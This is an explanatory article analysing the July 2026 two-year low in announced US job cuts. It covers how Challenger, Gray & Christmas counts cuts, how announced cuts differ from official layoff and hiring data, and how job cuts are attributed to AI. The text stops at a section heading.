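# The fall in US job cuts in July 2026 and what it says about AI and employment

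## What was reported in August 2026, and the terms needed to read it

US employers announced 33,429 job cuts in July 2026, the fewest in any month for two years. CBS News reported the figure on 6 August in *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* (2026), and read it as a sign that the labor market remained resilient despite AI and the inflation that came with the war in Iran. A low count of job cuts is good news for people who have jobs, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI is reducing employment, because an employer can shrink its workforce without announcing cuts.

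The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). The firm sells executive coaching and outplacement, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, usually at the former employer's expense. In its monthly Challenger report, the firm counts the job cuts and hiring plans that US employers have announced, and gives annual job-cut totals going back to 1989. July's total for job cuts was 27% below June's 45,849 and 46% below July 2025's 62,075. The last month with a lower total was July 2024, at 25,885. No later month of 2026 has had a total as low so far. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put October at 43,994 and November at 75,321.

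There were good reasons to expect a higher number in July. Employers had announced 1,206,374 cuts in 2025, a total raised by reductions in the federal workforce. That was the most since 2009, excluding the pandemic year of 2020, and about 60% above the annual average since 1989. Employers announced another 97,006 cuts in May 2026, almost three times July's figure. ABC13 Houston reported in *Jobs report shows US unexpectedly lost jobs in July* (2026) that the Iran war had set off a surge in prices and a historic oil shock. AI was also the reason employers cited most for their cuts, for the fifth month in a row. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, concluded that AI was "shifting the labor market" but "not dismantling it".

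### Announced cuts, layoffs, quits and attrition

CBS opened its story by reporting that "layoffs" had fallen to a two-year low, but then gave a number for announced job cuts, which are different from layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas made the same slip in its own release, putting "July layoffs plunge to 33,429" above a first sentence about cuts that employers had announced.

The wording drifted further from the data in the following months. On 3 September, in CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in August fell to their lowest level in 4 years* (2026), Megan Cerullo wrote that companies had cut nearly 530,000 workers since January. That figure counts announced cuts, and this source doesn't show how many of the workers had left. August's 52,881 announced cuts were also well above July's 33,429, so August was not the lowest month in four years. The total for January to August was the lowest since 2022.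 CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) likewise called September's 43,281 a four-year low. Both months may have been low for the time of year, but someone who followed the headlines would have thought that layoffs kept reaching new lows, when the monthly count had already risen from July.

An *announced job cut* is a job that an employer has said it plans to eliminate, whether or not anyone has left yet. For example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which Blumenfeld listed among that month's developments. The outplacement firm records the figure as announced, even when an employer gives a range or spreads the cuts over several years. Some of the workers counted will keep their jobs for years, and a company that changes its mind may never dismiss them.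 Not all announced cuts involve dismissals. Of the 477,033 cuts announced from January to July 2026, the firm attributed 9,819 to voluntary severance and buyouts, in which workers accept money to leave.

A *layoff* is a dismissal that has taken place and was not the worker's fault. The main official source of data on layoffs is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces by the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. JOLTS has no separate figure for layoffs. Its category "layoffs and discharges" also includes people fired for cause and seasonal workers whose jobs end, according to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*.

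The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) estimates that there were 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in July, about fifty times the number of cuts that employers announced that month. The two figures differ because most dismissals happen without a public announcement. For example, employers don't issue a press release when a seasonal worker's contract runs out.

A *quit* is a departure that the worker chooses, other than retirement. The Bureau counts retirements under "other separations", along with deaths, departures due to disability, and transfers to another site of the same employer. There were 3.1 million quits in July, almost twice the number of dismissals.

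*Attrition* is the shrinking of a workforce when employers do not replace people who quit or retire. Unlike a quit or a layoff, which is a single event that can be counted, attrition depends on both departures and hiring over time. When an accountant resigns, JOLTS counts one quit whether the firm advertises the post or abolishes it, and the firm does not have to tell anyone which it did.

Announcements and layoffs can move in opposite directions. On 3 December 2026 the outplacement firm reported that announced cuts had risen by 71% in November, to their highest level since May. On the same day the Labor Department reported 181,000 weekly initial jobless claims, or new applications for unemployment benefits, which usually rise soon after layoffs do. That was the lowest level since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could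 grow* (2026). The two reports are consistent because the claims came from people who had already lost their jobs, and many of the workers covered by November's announcements had not.

### How employment can fall without layoffs

The number of people in work changes only when somebody joins a payroll or leaves one. That gives an identity, which holds for a single firm and for the whole country:

**change in employment = hires − quits − layoffs − other departures**

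When official figures are used, the layoffs term has to include other discharges, and other departures are what the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls "other separations". The Bureau calls all the terms on the right flow measures because they cover everything that happened during a month, whereas a stock measure describes a single day. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the reason for any particular hire or departure.

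The Bureau estimated 5.1 million hires and 5.1 million separations nationwide in July 2026, so employment did not change to the nearest hundred thousand. The separations included 3.1 million quits, 1.7 million layoffs and discharges, and about 0.3 million of other kinds. The Bureau's separate and much larger payroll survey, the source of the monthly jobs report, showed that employment fell by 23,000, which is less than half of one percent of the month's hires.

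Net job growth is the small difference between two very large flows, hires and departures, so a slight change in hiring can change it a lot. Wiseman (2026), in *US job openings rise slightly to 7.3 million*, put average job growth in 2026 at 61,000 a month. If employers had hired a little over 1% fewer people, with every kind of departure unchanged, there would have been no growth, even though no more workers would have lost jobs and the count of announced cuts would have been the same.

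A single firm makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees, that 2% of its staff quit each month, and that it replaces nobody. It loses 20 people in the first month and has 980. In the second month it loses 2% of 980, which leaves about 960. The next three months bring it to 941, 922 and 904. In general, the number left after *t* months is

1,000 × (1 − 0.02)^*t*

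and for five months this gives 903.9. The company has lost almost a tenth of its workforce without one layoff. If it carried on for a full year, it would have about 785 people.

Two other companies have 1,000 employees each and the same quit rate. Both replace everyone who quits, and both announce 96 job cuts and carry them out on the last day of the fifth month. One also opens a new department that day and hires 150 people.

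| Company | Hires | Quits | Layoffs | Announced cuts | Staff after five months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces nobody | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 904 |
| Replaces those who quit, dismisses 96 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 904 |
| Does the same, and opens a new department | 250 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 1,054 |

The first two companies end up the same size, but only the second adds to a count of job cuts. The third adds as much as the second, even though it has grown. The difference between the first two is large for the people concerned. At the second company, 96 people lost their jobs, whereas the 96 who left the first did so by choice, and the loss falls on job seekers who would otherwise have been hired to replace them.

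A quit rate of 2% a month is realistic. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for September, the rate for the whole economy was 2.1%, compared with 1.0% for layoffs and discharges. A complete stop to hiring is less realistic, since most firms must fill some posts. If the company in the example replaced half of those who quit, it would have about 951 people after five months. Attrition also depends on workers being willing to leave. Hartman (2026), in *A frozen job market means nobody's getting laid off*, reported that economists thought workers had become too nervous to leave for better jobs. A company waiting for resignations will shrink more slowly when other companies have also stopped hiring.

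Employment fell in July, the month with the fewest announced job cuts in two years, much like the pattern in the example. The Bureau published the payroll figure on 7 August, within a day of the CBS story. Payrolls fell by 23,000, while forecasters had expected a gain of 88,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. loses 23,000 nonfarm jobs in July, missing expectations* (2026).

One month is limited evidence, and July's payroll figure was pulled down by local government education, which lost 50,000 jobs. Without that drop, payrolls would have risen by 27,000. Jeff Schulze, a strategist at ClearBridge Investments, told reporters that such losses are typical at the end of the school year and usually reverse in the fall. July does show that payrolls can fall without a rise in layoffs. This happened again in November, when payrolls slipped by 6,000 while jobless claims were close to historic lows.

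Economists use *low-hire, low-fire* to describe a labor market like this one, where employers neither dismiss nor recruit many people. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, told Wiseman at the start of September that the market was low-hire, low-fire again, and that the war and higher borrowing costs were making companies cautious. But Jay Hatfield, who runs the investment firm Infrastructure Capital Advisors, suggested to Hartman that the market might instead simply be steady, with some sectors shrinking while others expanded.

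CBS's word "resilient" therefore needs to be read with some care. July's count supports the view that employers were not planning many dismissals, and the low level of jobless claims, which CBS News also cited, supports it better. Neither number measures hiring. The Challenger report does include hiring plans, but these came to 16,095 in July, against 5.1 million actual hires, which is too small a sample to use for the hires term of the identity. Andy Challenger seems to have seen the difficulty, because when the August count came out, he told CBS News that he would like to see more hiring to go with the low number of layoffs.

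### Which evidence can answer which question

AI could affect several terms in the identity. A company that starts using software for customer service may dismiss the staff, which raises layoffs and perhaps announced cuts. It may instead wait for them to leave and not replace them, which lowers hires without adding to any count of cuts. It may also raise hires by taking on engineers to run the software, or by growing because its costs have fallen. No single series covers all of these effects, and the identity doesn't show whether a job was eliminated because software made it unnecessary or because high interest rates made it unaffordable.

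The Challenger report counts the job cuts that employers have made public and lists the reasons they gave. Those reasons may not be true, since a company may prefer to blame AI for a cut that it made mainly for other reasons, a practice known as *AI washing*. Official sources (JOLTS, the payroll survey, the unemployment rate and jobless claims) show how many people employers actually dismissed and hired, and whether employment rose or fell. These figures measure the terms of the identity directly, but they don't record whether AI was a cause.

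To test whether AI has changed employment, economists compare occupations by their *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. If employment falls in more exposed occupations but holds up in similar, less exposed ones, AI is a plausible cause, provided nothing else hit the exposed group at the same time. This comparison comes closest to showing whether AI is reducing employment, and it can detect reduced hiring as well as layoffs.

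Surveys of employers, economists and workers can cover things that have not happened yet or that leave no record, such as how many jobs a company expects to have next year, whether a manager has left a post empty because of AI, and how worried staff are. But people's expectations about AI and employment may turn out to be wrong.

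## How announced job cuts are counted, and why the total fell

From January to July 2026, US employers announced 41% fewer job cuts than in the same months of 2025. Most of that fall came from the federal government, which had announced almost 300,000 cuts early in 2025 and did not repeat them. The drop in July was spread across most industries and had little to do with government. Both comparisons depend on how Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts cuts, and some of its rules can change a month's total by thousands.

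### How the firm compiles the count

CME Group (2026), which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, describes the Challenger, Gray & Christmas series as based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. Those departments receive WARN notices, which US law requires larger employers to file before a mass layoff or plant closing. But Challenger must use other sources too. *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) includes a 7% reduction that the card company Visa announced itself, and the loss of 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, which a union publicized in a press release and a local news site then covered. Federal law generally requires a WARN notice only when at least 50 people at a site will lose their jobs, so the nursing cuts would not have triggered one.

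The Montefiore case also shows that coverage is uneven. CME Group warns that the count leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a long period. The nurses' jobs were a small batch, but they were counted because the nurses' union objected in public. The firm would probably never have heard of the same cut at a hospital without a union.

One advantage of WARN notices over the Challenger count is that they give the date people will lose their jobs. For example, *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reported that Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream would lay off 1,543 workers in California on 19 December. The Challenger total for a month includes every cut announced in that month, whether it takes effect in two weeks or in four years. In November 2025 the forecasting consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) judged that Challenger announcements were tracking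 actual layoffs less closely than before, and that WARN notices were the better leading indicator.

Some announced cuts do not remove anyone from a job. CME Group (2026) pointed out in its note on April's figures that employers may be eliminating openings that were unfilled or only planned. A company that deletes 100 vacant posts can add 100 to the total while its payroll stays the same. The count can also include people who accept early retirement, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026).

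The firm records the figure as announced, but it is unclear how this rule applies to a range, such as a company's plan to cut 20% to 30% of its staff. O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, an older reference work, adds that the firm does not revise past data. A plan that an employer later abandons would therefore stay in the total.

The firm lists each cut either where it will happen or at the employer's headquarters, depending on which location the announcement gives. In 2025 it listed 303,778 cuts in the District of Columbia, a quarter of the national total, although most federal employees work outside the capital. The state figures are therefore a poor guide to where people are losing their jobs.

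Statisticians usually remove regular seasonal patterns from monthly data so that readers can compare one month with the next, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not. CME Group therefore advises comparing July 2026 with July 2025 rather than with June. That is sensible if the earlier month was typical, but several months of 2025 were very unusual.

The firm also has a commercial interest in publicizing job cuts, since it sells outplacement services and the count puts its name in the news every month. Blumenfeld's post on the June figures ends with an invitation to buy those services. But there is little sign that the firm inflates the totals. It advertised July's low number as a plunge, and journalists can check the larger entries against employers' public statements. In January 2026 it also corrected its previous monthly report, which had compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve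 months of 2024. The commercial interest matters more where its staff have to use judgment, above all in deciding which reason to record for a cut.

### The monthly totals and the longer record

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 49,795 | 108,435 | +118% |
| February | 172,017 | 48,307 | −72% |
| March | 275,240 | 60,620 | −78% |
| April | 105,441 | 83,387 | −21% |
| May | 93,816 | 97,006 | +3% |
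| June | 47,999 | 45,849 | −4% |
| July | 62,075 | 33,429 | −46% |
| August | 85,979 | 52,881 | −38% |
| September | 54,064 | 43,281 | −20% |
| October | 153,074 | 43,994 | −71% |
| November | 71,321 | 75,321 | +6% |
| December | 35,553 | not yet published | |
| **January to November** | **1,170,821** | **692,510** | **−41%** |

Employers announced few job cuts in July 2026, but only about 2,000 fewer than in December 2025. July's total was a little over half the monthly average for 1989 to 2025, which was about 62,700 cuts, or 752,194 a year. But recessions raise that average. Employers announced almost 2 million cuts in 2001 and 2.3 million in 2020.

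The July 2026 total was a two-year low, but monthly cuts were much lower in 2021. In the third quarter of that year, employers announced 52,560 cuts, or about 17,500 a month, the lowest quarterly total since 1997. The monthly average was below the July 2026 total in each of the six quarters from April 2021 to September 2022. July's total was close to the 2017 monthly average of about 34,900.

Summer is also often a slow season for announcements. Cuts average 176,025 in the third quarter, the lowest of the four, compared with 207,756 in the first. When June's total was less than half of May's, Andy Challenger told Blumenfeld that such a slowdown was typical of the summer months. The pattern doesn't hold every year, since cuts rose from June to July in 2025, but it is one reason not to read much into the 27% fall from June to July 2026.

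### Where the fall came from

In early 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) led a large reduction of the federal workforce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 293,753 of that year's announced cuts to DOGE, more than to any other reason. That figure includes cuts among federal contractors. The firm attributed another 20,976 cuts to the loss of federal funding at companies and nonprofits. When the firm grouped cuts by industry instead of by reason, government accounted for 308,167 in 2025, including 279,445 in the first quarter.

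Nothing similar happened in 2026, so the year-to-date total was bound to fall. The table below breaks down the fall for January to July.

| | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 806,383 | 477,033 | −329,350 | −41% |
| Government | 292,294 | 20,752 | −271,542 | −93% |
| All except government | 514,089 | 456,281 | −57,808 | −11% |
| *of which:* Retail | 80,487 | 12,946 | −67,541 | −84% |
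| Services | 53,438 | 23,942 | −29,496 | −55% |
| Warehousing | 38,943 | 16,328 | −22,615 | −58% |
| Technology | 89,251 | 149,023 | +59,772 | +67% |
| Transportation | 10,353 | 41,748 | +31,395 | +303% |
| Pharmaceutical | 3,321 | 13,666 | +10,345 | +312% |

Government accounted for about 82% of the drop in announced cuts (271,542 of 329,350). Outside government, announced cuts fell by only 11%, so the 41% overall decline is weak evidence that companies had become much less inclined to shed staff.

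The 11% fall is the net result of large movements in both directions. Outside government, twelve industries together announced about 131,000 more cuts than a year before, and seventeen together announced about 189,000 fewer. Retail's fall alone was larger than the net fall for all employers outside government. Announced cuts rose by 2% if government and retail are excluded, but fell by 28% if government and technology are excluded.

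Both calculations are correct, but they suggest different explanations. The first makes the decline look like the end of a bad year for retailers, which in 2025 faced tariff uncertainty, higher prices and changes in what consumers bought. The second makes technology look like an exception at a time when most employers were cutting fewer jobs, and it is more relevant to AI because technology employers have cited AI most often as the reason for cuts. But the extra 59,772 technology cuts don't measure AI's effect alone, since technology companies also cut jobs because they had hired too many people in earlier years.

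Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked the 303% rise in transportation cuts to high costs and changes in trade, but the rise may also depend on how the firm classifies delivery companies. In October 2025 the parcel company UPS announced 48,000 cuts, yet Challenger's transportation total for all of 2025 was only 19,855. Challenger must have counted UPS in another industry, evidently warehousing, where the total rose from 41,556 at the end of August to 95,317 at the end of the year. If it counted delivery companies under transportation in 2026, some of the increase came from reclassification.

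July's figures look quite different from those for the year to date. Government announced 3,666 cuts in July 2025 and 2,962 in July 2026, so it contributed only 704 to a total fall of 28,646. Excluding government, July's cuts fell 48%, from 58,409 to 30,467. Cuts were lower than a year earlier in 23 of the 30 industries. Media companies contributed the most to the fall, about 4,100 cuts, or a seventh of it. Finance was the main exception, with cuts rising from 1,096 to 3,157.

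That breadth makes July's fall better evidence of a change among private employers than the 41% figure is. There was little evidence of such a change before July, since cuts outside government in the first half of 2026 were only about 7% lower than a year earlier. July alone accounted for almost half of the decline over the seven months. But July 2025 was a high base for comparison. Employers had announced 25,885 cuts in July 2024, so the July 2026 total was 46% lower than a year earlier but 29% higher than two years earlier.

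Employers announced 477,033 cuts from January to July 2026, slightly more than the 460,530 they announced in the same months of 2024. Most of the fall from 2025 to 2026 was therefore a return to the 2024 level. Government cuts account for only part of the 2025 increase. Employers outside government announced about 898,000 cuts in the whole of 2025, 24% more than in 2024.

Andy Challenger made a similar point in April. According to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026), he said that, without the federal layoffs, announcements in 2026 were closely following the pattern of 2025. The first-quarter figures are consistent with this. Employers outside government announced 217,607 cuts in the first quarter of 2025, and all employers, including government, announced 217,362 in the first quarter of 2026.

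Private employers accounted for much more of the fall in announced job cuts by November than in July, although the total for the year to date was down 41% in both months. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026) put the fall excluding government at 15% for January to August. By the end of November it had reached about 22%, calculated from the firm's published figures for government and for all employers. Government's share of the total decline had by then dropped from 82% to 59%.

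### From August to November

Cuts rose by 58% in August, to 52,881, but that was still the lowest August total since 2022. Andy Challenger described it as about average for an August since the mid-2010s. The number could seem discouraging when compared with July, or encouraging when compared with the previous August.

Most of the August increase came from a few announcements. Consumer products companies announced 10,057 cuts, up from 1,597 in July, mainly because of Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. Cuts at food producers rose from 1,310 to 7,982, and the meat company Tyson, which was short of cattle, accounted for nearly a third of the August figure. Cuts at telecommunications companies rose from 1,064 to 4,113, almost all of them from one restructuring. Cuts at technology companies fell to 6,103, the sector's lowest monthly total of the year up to then.

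The totals for September and October were 43,281 and 43,994. Bramwell (2026) reported in *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* that October's total was the lowest for that month since 2023. It was also 22% below the 2015 to 2025 October average of 56,348 (CME Group, 2026). The comparison with the average is a fairer measure of how low the October total was than the 71% fall from October 2025, when employers announced an exceptional number of cuts.

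July was the lowest month of a quiet period rather than an isolated dip. Employers announced an average of about 43,400 cuts a month from July to October, compared with about 73,900 in the first half of the year. Much of the difference came from technology companies, which announced 38,242 cuts in May (CME Group, 2026), more than employers in all industries announced in July.

The quiet period ended in November, when employers announced 75,321 cuts, the most for any November since 2022 and 59% above the November average for 2015 to 2025. Consumer products companies announced 16,807, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Insurers announced 5,711, the most on record for that industry and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses announced 6,327, up from 1,386 a year earlier. According to Inland News Today's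 *November layoffs highest in years* (2026), employers attributed a third of the month's cuts to market and economic conditions and a smaller share to AI.

### How one announcement can move a month

Procter & Gamble's plan is a good test of how the firm handles ranges, long timetables and locations. On 19 November the company told investors it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030 as it automated more of its supply chain. The cuts will include contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026).

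How many jobs the percentages represent depends on how many people work in product supply. *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), an article in the Austrian business magazine trend, reports that the company had earlier put the number of employees in the affected areas at 52,000, in 35 countries. Based on that figure, the plan would eliminate between 10,400 and 15,600 jobs, or more if the 52,000 does not include the contractors.

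The November totals suggest but do not prove that Challenger, Gray & Christmas used the top of the range. Blumenfeld reported 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380 in November 2025. An entry of 15,600 would fit within both the Ohio total and the total for consumer products, and would account for almost all of the Ohio cuts. An entry of 10,400 would mean that other Ohio employers announced about 5,400 cuts, which is possible but high for a state where all employers together had averaged about 2,200 a month from January to August.

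If the firm did enter 15,600 cuts, it listed them all in Ohio and included jobs in as many as 35 countries in a count that most people read as a measure of the American labor market. It would also have put four years of cuts into one month. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, 15,600 cuts come to a little over 300 a month. The company may not need to dismiss many people to reach that total. The national quit rate is 2.1% a month. If the company's product-supply staff quit at half that rate and it replaced none of them, it would lose 30% of them in under three years.

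The effect on November's total is easy to calculate:

| Jobs entered for Procter & Gamble | Rest of November | Compared with October | Compared with November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,321 | +71% | +6% |
| 10,400 (20%) | 64,921 | +48% | −9% |
| 15,600 (30%) | 59,721 | +36% | −16% |

Employers announced only 4,000 more job cuts in November 2026 than in November 2025. If the firm counted more than 4,000 jobs for Procter & Gamble, the total would have fallen from the previous year without that plan. The increase from October doesn't depend on the plan, because cuts still rose by at least a third after subtracting the largest plausible figure for it. But most months include a large announcement, so subtracting one only from November makes that month's total too low compared with the others.

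October 2025 shows the same effect on a larger scale. Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025) listed 48,000 cuts at UPS and 14,000 at Amazon among the month's 153,000. If the firm counted both in full, two companies accounted for about 40% of the total. Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at Bard College, told Marketplace that the labor market was slowly moving towards a vicious cycle. Announced cuts then halved in November, fell to 35,553 in December and rose to 108,435 in January, so a trend inferred from any one of those months would have been wrong within two months.

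For this reason, several months of totals, with government cuts counted separately, are better evidence than any single month's total. The relatively low job cuts from July to October are therefore stronger evidence than July's two-year low alone.

### Announced hiring plans

Employers planned 16,095 hires in July 2026, up 47% from June and five times the 3,200 of July 2025. Aerospace and defense companies planned the most, 4,625, followed by technology companies with 2,470 and carmakers and their suppliers with 2,068. From January to July, employers planned 107,500 hires, up 25% from the same months of 2025. Andy Challenger cited that increase when he argued that AI was not dismantling the labor market.

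The count of announced hiring is weak support for such a large claim, because employers rarely announce ordinary hiring. A hospital replacing a nurse or a restaurant hiring a cook just advertises the job, so the count mostly covers new factories, big expansions and seasonal recruitment.

Seasonal jobs make up most of the planned hires in the annual figures. Employers announced 1,494 planned hires in August 2025 and 117,313 in September. Most of the increase came from retailers preparing for the holidays, as CME Group noted at the time. Of the 507,647 hires planned in 2025, 372,520, or 73%, were classed as seasonal. Industry totals can mislead for the same reason. Technology companies accounted for 258,599 of the year's planned hires, but only about 135,000 planned hires across all industries were not seasonal. At least 123,000 of the technology jobs must therefore have been seasonal, so the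 technology total is a poor measure of demand for programmers.

The comparison of hiring plans with the previous year swings widely because holiday recruitment dominates the count, and big employers don't always announce it in the same month. Hiring plans for the year to date were up 25% in July and 37% in August. CBS News then reported an increase of only 3% through September, and by November the figure was back at 36%. Actual hiring did not change this sharply over those months.

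Employers can announce many hiring plans even as employment collapses, because some expand quickly while many others cut staff. This happened in 2020, when employers announced 3.2 million planned hires, by far the most of any year from 2016 to 2025, and 2.3 million job cuts, the most on record. They announced plans to hire 824,610 people in March 2020 alone, as the pandemic closed much of the economy.

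Hiring plans also take time to become jobs, and some never do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported another 12,325 planned hires in August, but Andy Challenger said employers did not seem to be filling the positions quickly. Manufacturers accounted for almost half of the hires planned since January, and he questioned whether employers would find workers with the right skills.

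## Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

US employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). That was about 21% of all announced cuts, and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. This count depends on what companies chose to say about their decisions and on how Challenger, Gray & Christmas classified their statements. It is probably too high for some kinds of company and too low for others.

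### How a cut gets the AI label

The outplacement firm gives each announced cut a single reason. The cuts listed under each reason for July 2026 add up exactly to the month's total of 33,429, so a company that blames both AI and weak sales is still counted under one heading. The firm has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023, and uses the label "Artificial Intelligence" when an employer ties its cuts directly to AI. It uses "Technological Update (possibly AI)" when an employer says that new technology was the main reason but only alludes to AI. The firm doesn't investigate whether the stated reason is true. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) pointed out that the count is not an independent measure of what caused each cut.

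Challenger, Gray & Christmas used two July cases to illustrate the ambiguity. The first, which it called straightforward, was Visa's 7% reduction. Visa attributed the cuts to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted them under AI. But an efficiency push is also a form of cost-cutting, which Challenger lists as a separate reason. Visa was also describing a change it expected, and cuts can be counted under AI even if software has not yet taken over anyone's tasks.

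The second case was the loss of 12 nursing posts at Montefiore, a hospital system. The nurses worked in utilization review, which means checking whether treatment is medically necessary and whether an insurer should pay for it. Montefiore cut the posts once it had begun using a product made by the software company Datavant. The nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association, responded with a class-action grievance and accused Montefiore of replacing people with AI. Hospital leaders told the local news site Gothamist that this claim was "misleading". Datavant advertises AI tools, but Montefiore had not made clear which product it was using, so the outplacement firm labeled the cuts "possibly AI".

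Under the nurses' new contract, the hospital would have to meet union leaders if it replaced workers with AI. This gave the union a reason to call the software AI and the hospital a reason to reject that description.

The Montefiore case is still the more specific of the two, because it is clear which jobs disappeared, what work the nurses did and whose software the hospital bought. Visa's explanation covers 7% of a large company and doesn't include any particular task. Yet of the two, only Visa's cuts count toward the AI total, because the firm that compiles it goes by how openly an employer talks about AI. The only health care cuts the firm had ever labeled as AI were 39 at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

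### How a change in wording affects the growth rate

Challenger, Gray & Christmas labeled only 12 job cuts "possibly AI" in the first eight months of 2026, all of them at Montefiore. In 2025, the firm recorded 20,219 cuts as technological updates. Its report *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) described that category as including automation as well as possible uses of AI. In 2026 automation has a separate category, and the two categories together total only 1,365 cuts through August.

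Employers who would have talked about "technology" in 2025 may now be naming AI. Andy Challenger said in August that companies' messaging had swung "from hedging to aggressively citing it". If so, some of the growth in AI-attributed cuts comes from plainer language. Adding technological updates to both years gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
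|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Labeled AI or technological update | 74,913 | 143,758 | +92% |

The 2026 figure in the second row leaves out any cuts attributed to technological updates after August, so the true increase is probably a little larger. On the broader definition, AI-attributed cuts roughly doubled. That is a large rise in a year when total cuts fell by 41%, but much smaller than the increase most readers will have seen.

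### The monthly series

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 17,375 | 946,426 | 2% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| January–February 2026 | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
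| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The AI figures for November 2025, January–February 2026 and September 2026 come from subtracting the published months from the running totals. The others are the firm's own counts.

Employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, more than half of them in October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) ranked AI as the second most cited reason that month, behind cost-cutting, which accounted for 50,437 cuts. In December, the number attributed to AI fell to 142. It then rose through the spring of 2026 to a peak of 38,579 in May, when CME Group listed AI as by far the leading reason for job cuts.

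Job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell by 22%, from 14,029 in June to 10,970 in July, the lowest count since the five-month run began in March. AI's share of all cuts still rose, from 31% to 33%, because cuts for other reasons fell faster, by 29%. A headline saying that AI was behind a third of job cuts would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the number fell.

In August, AI dropped to fourth among employers' stated reasons for job cuts. It accounted for 3,462 cuts, or 7% of the total, while cuts for other reasons more than doubled from July. If those other cuts had stayed at July's level, AI's share would have been 13%.

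Employers attributed an average of about 17,000 job cuts a month to AI in the first half of the year and about 4,900 a month from July to October. This decline accounts for roughly two-fifths of the fall in average monthly job cuts between the two periods.

The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October. AI systems improved over those months, so the fall is very unlikely to reflect a decline in AI's ability to do people's work. More plausibly, the count follows the timing of a few large restructurings, mostly at technology companies, and a company that has just dismissed thousands of people seldom does so again the next month. Companies may also have become warier of naming AI. The monthly figures can't separate these explanations, but either one makes the series a poor guide to how fast AI is displacing workers.

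AI-attributed cuts are also different from technology-industry cuts, although reports often mention them together. Technology companies announced 10,799 cuts in September, up 77% from August (李, 2026, *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*). Cuts attributed to AI rose by only about 500 across all industries. At least 6,800 of September's technology cuts must have had another stated reason.

### Who cited AI in November

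Andy Challenger said that AI "was back in a big way" in November, and that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing it as well as technology companies, Inland News Today reported. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons that month, so at least two-thirds of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI came from other industries.

However, much of the rise may come from one company. Insurance and technology cuts totaled 12,660, so even if employers attributed all of them to AI, at least 8,300 AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030 is the most likely source, because the company linked it to automation. If the outplacement firm counted the plan's cuts as AI-attributed, they made up between half and three-quarters of the month's AI count, depending on which end of the company's range the firm used.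 Other employers would then have attributed between 5,400 and 10,600 cuts to AI, more than in October but no more than in July.

Job cuts linked to AI have spread beyond technology companies. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reported that the insurer Allstate was also planning to reduce staff as part of an AI efficiency program. A technology company may cut jobs because it hired too many engineers during the pandemic or needs money for data centers. Those explanations are less likely at an insurer or a soap manufacturer, so cuts there are somewhat better evidence that employers expect AI to do the work. But a plan that runs to 2030 reflects what managers expect, and they could be wrong.

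### The case that the label overstates AI's role

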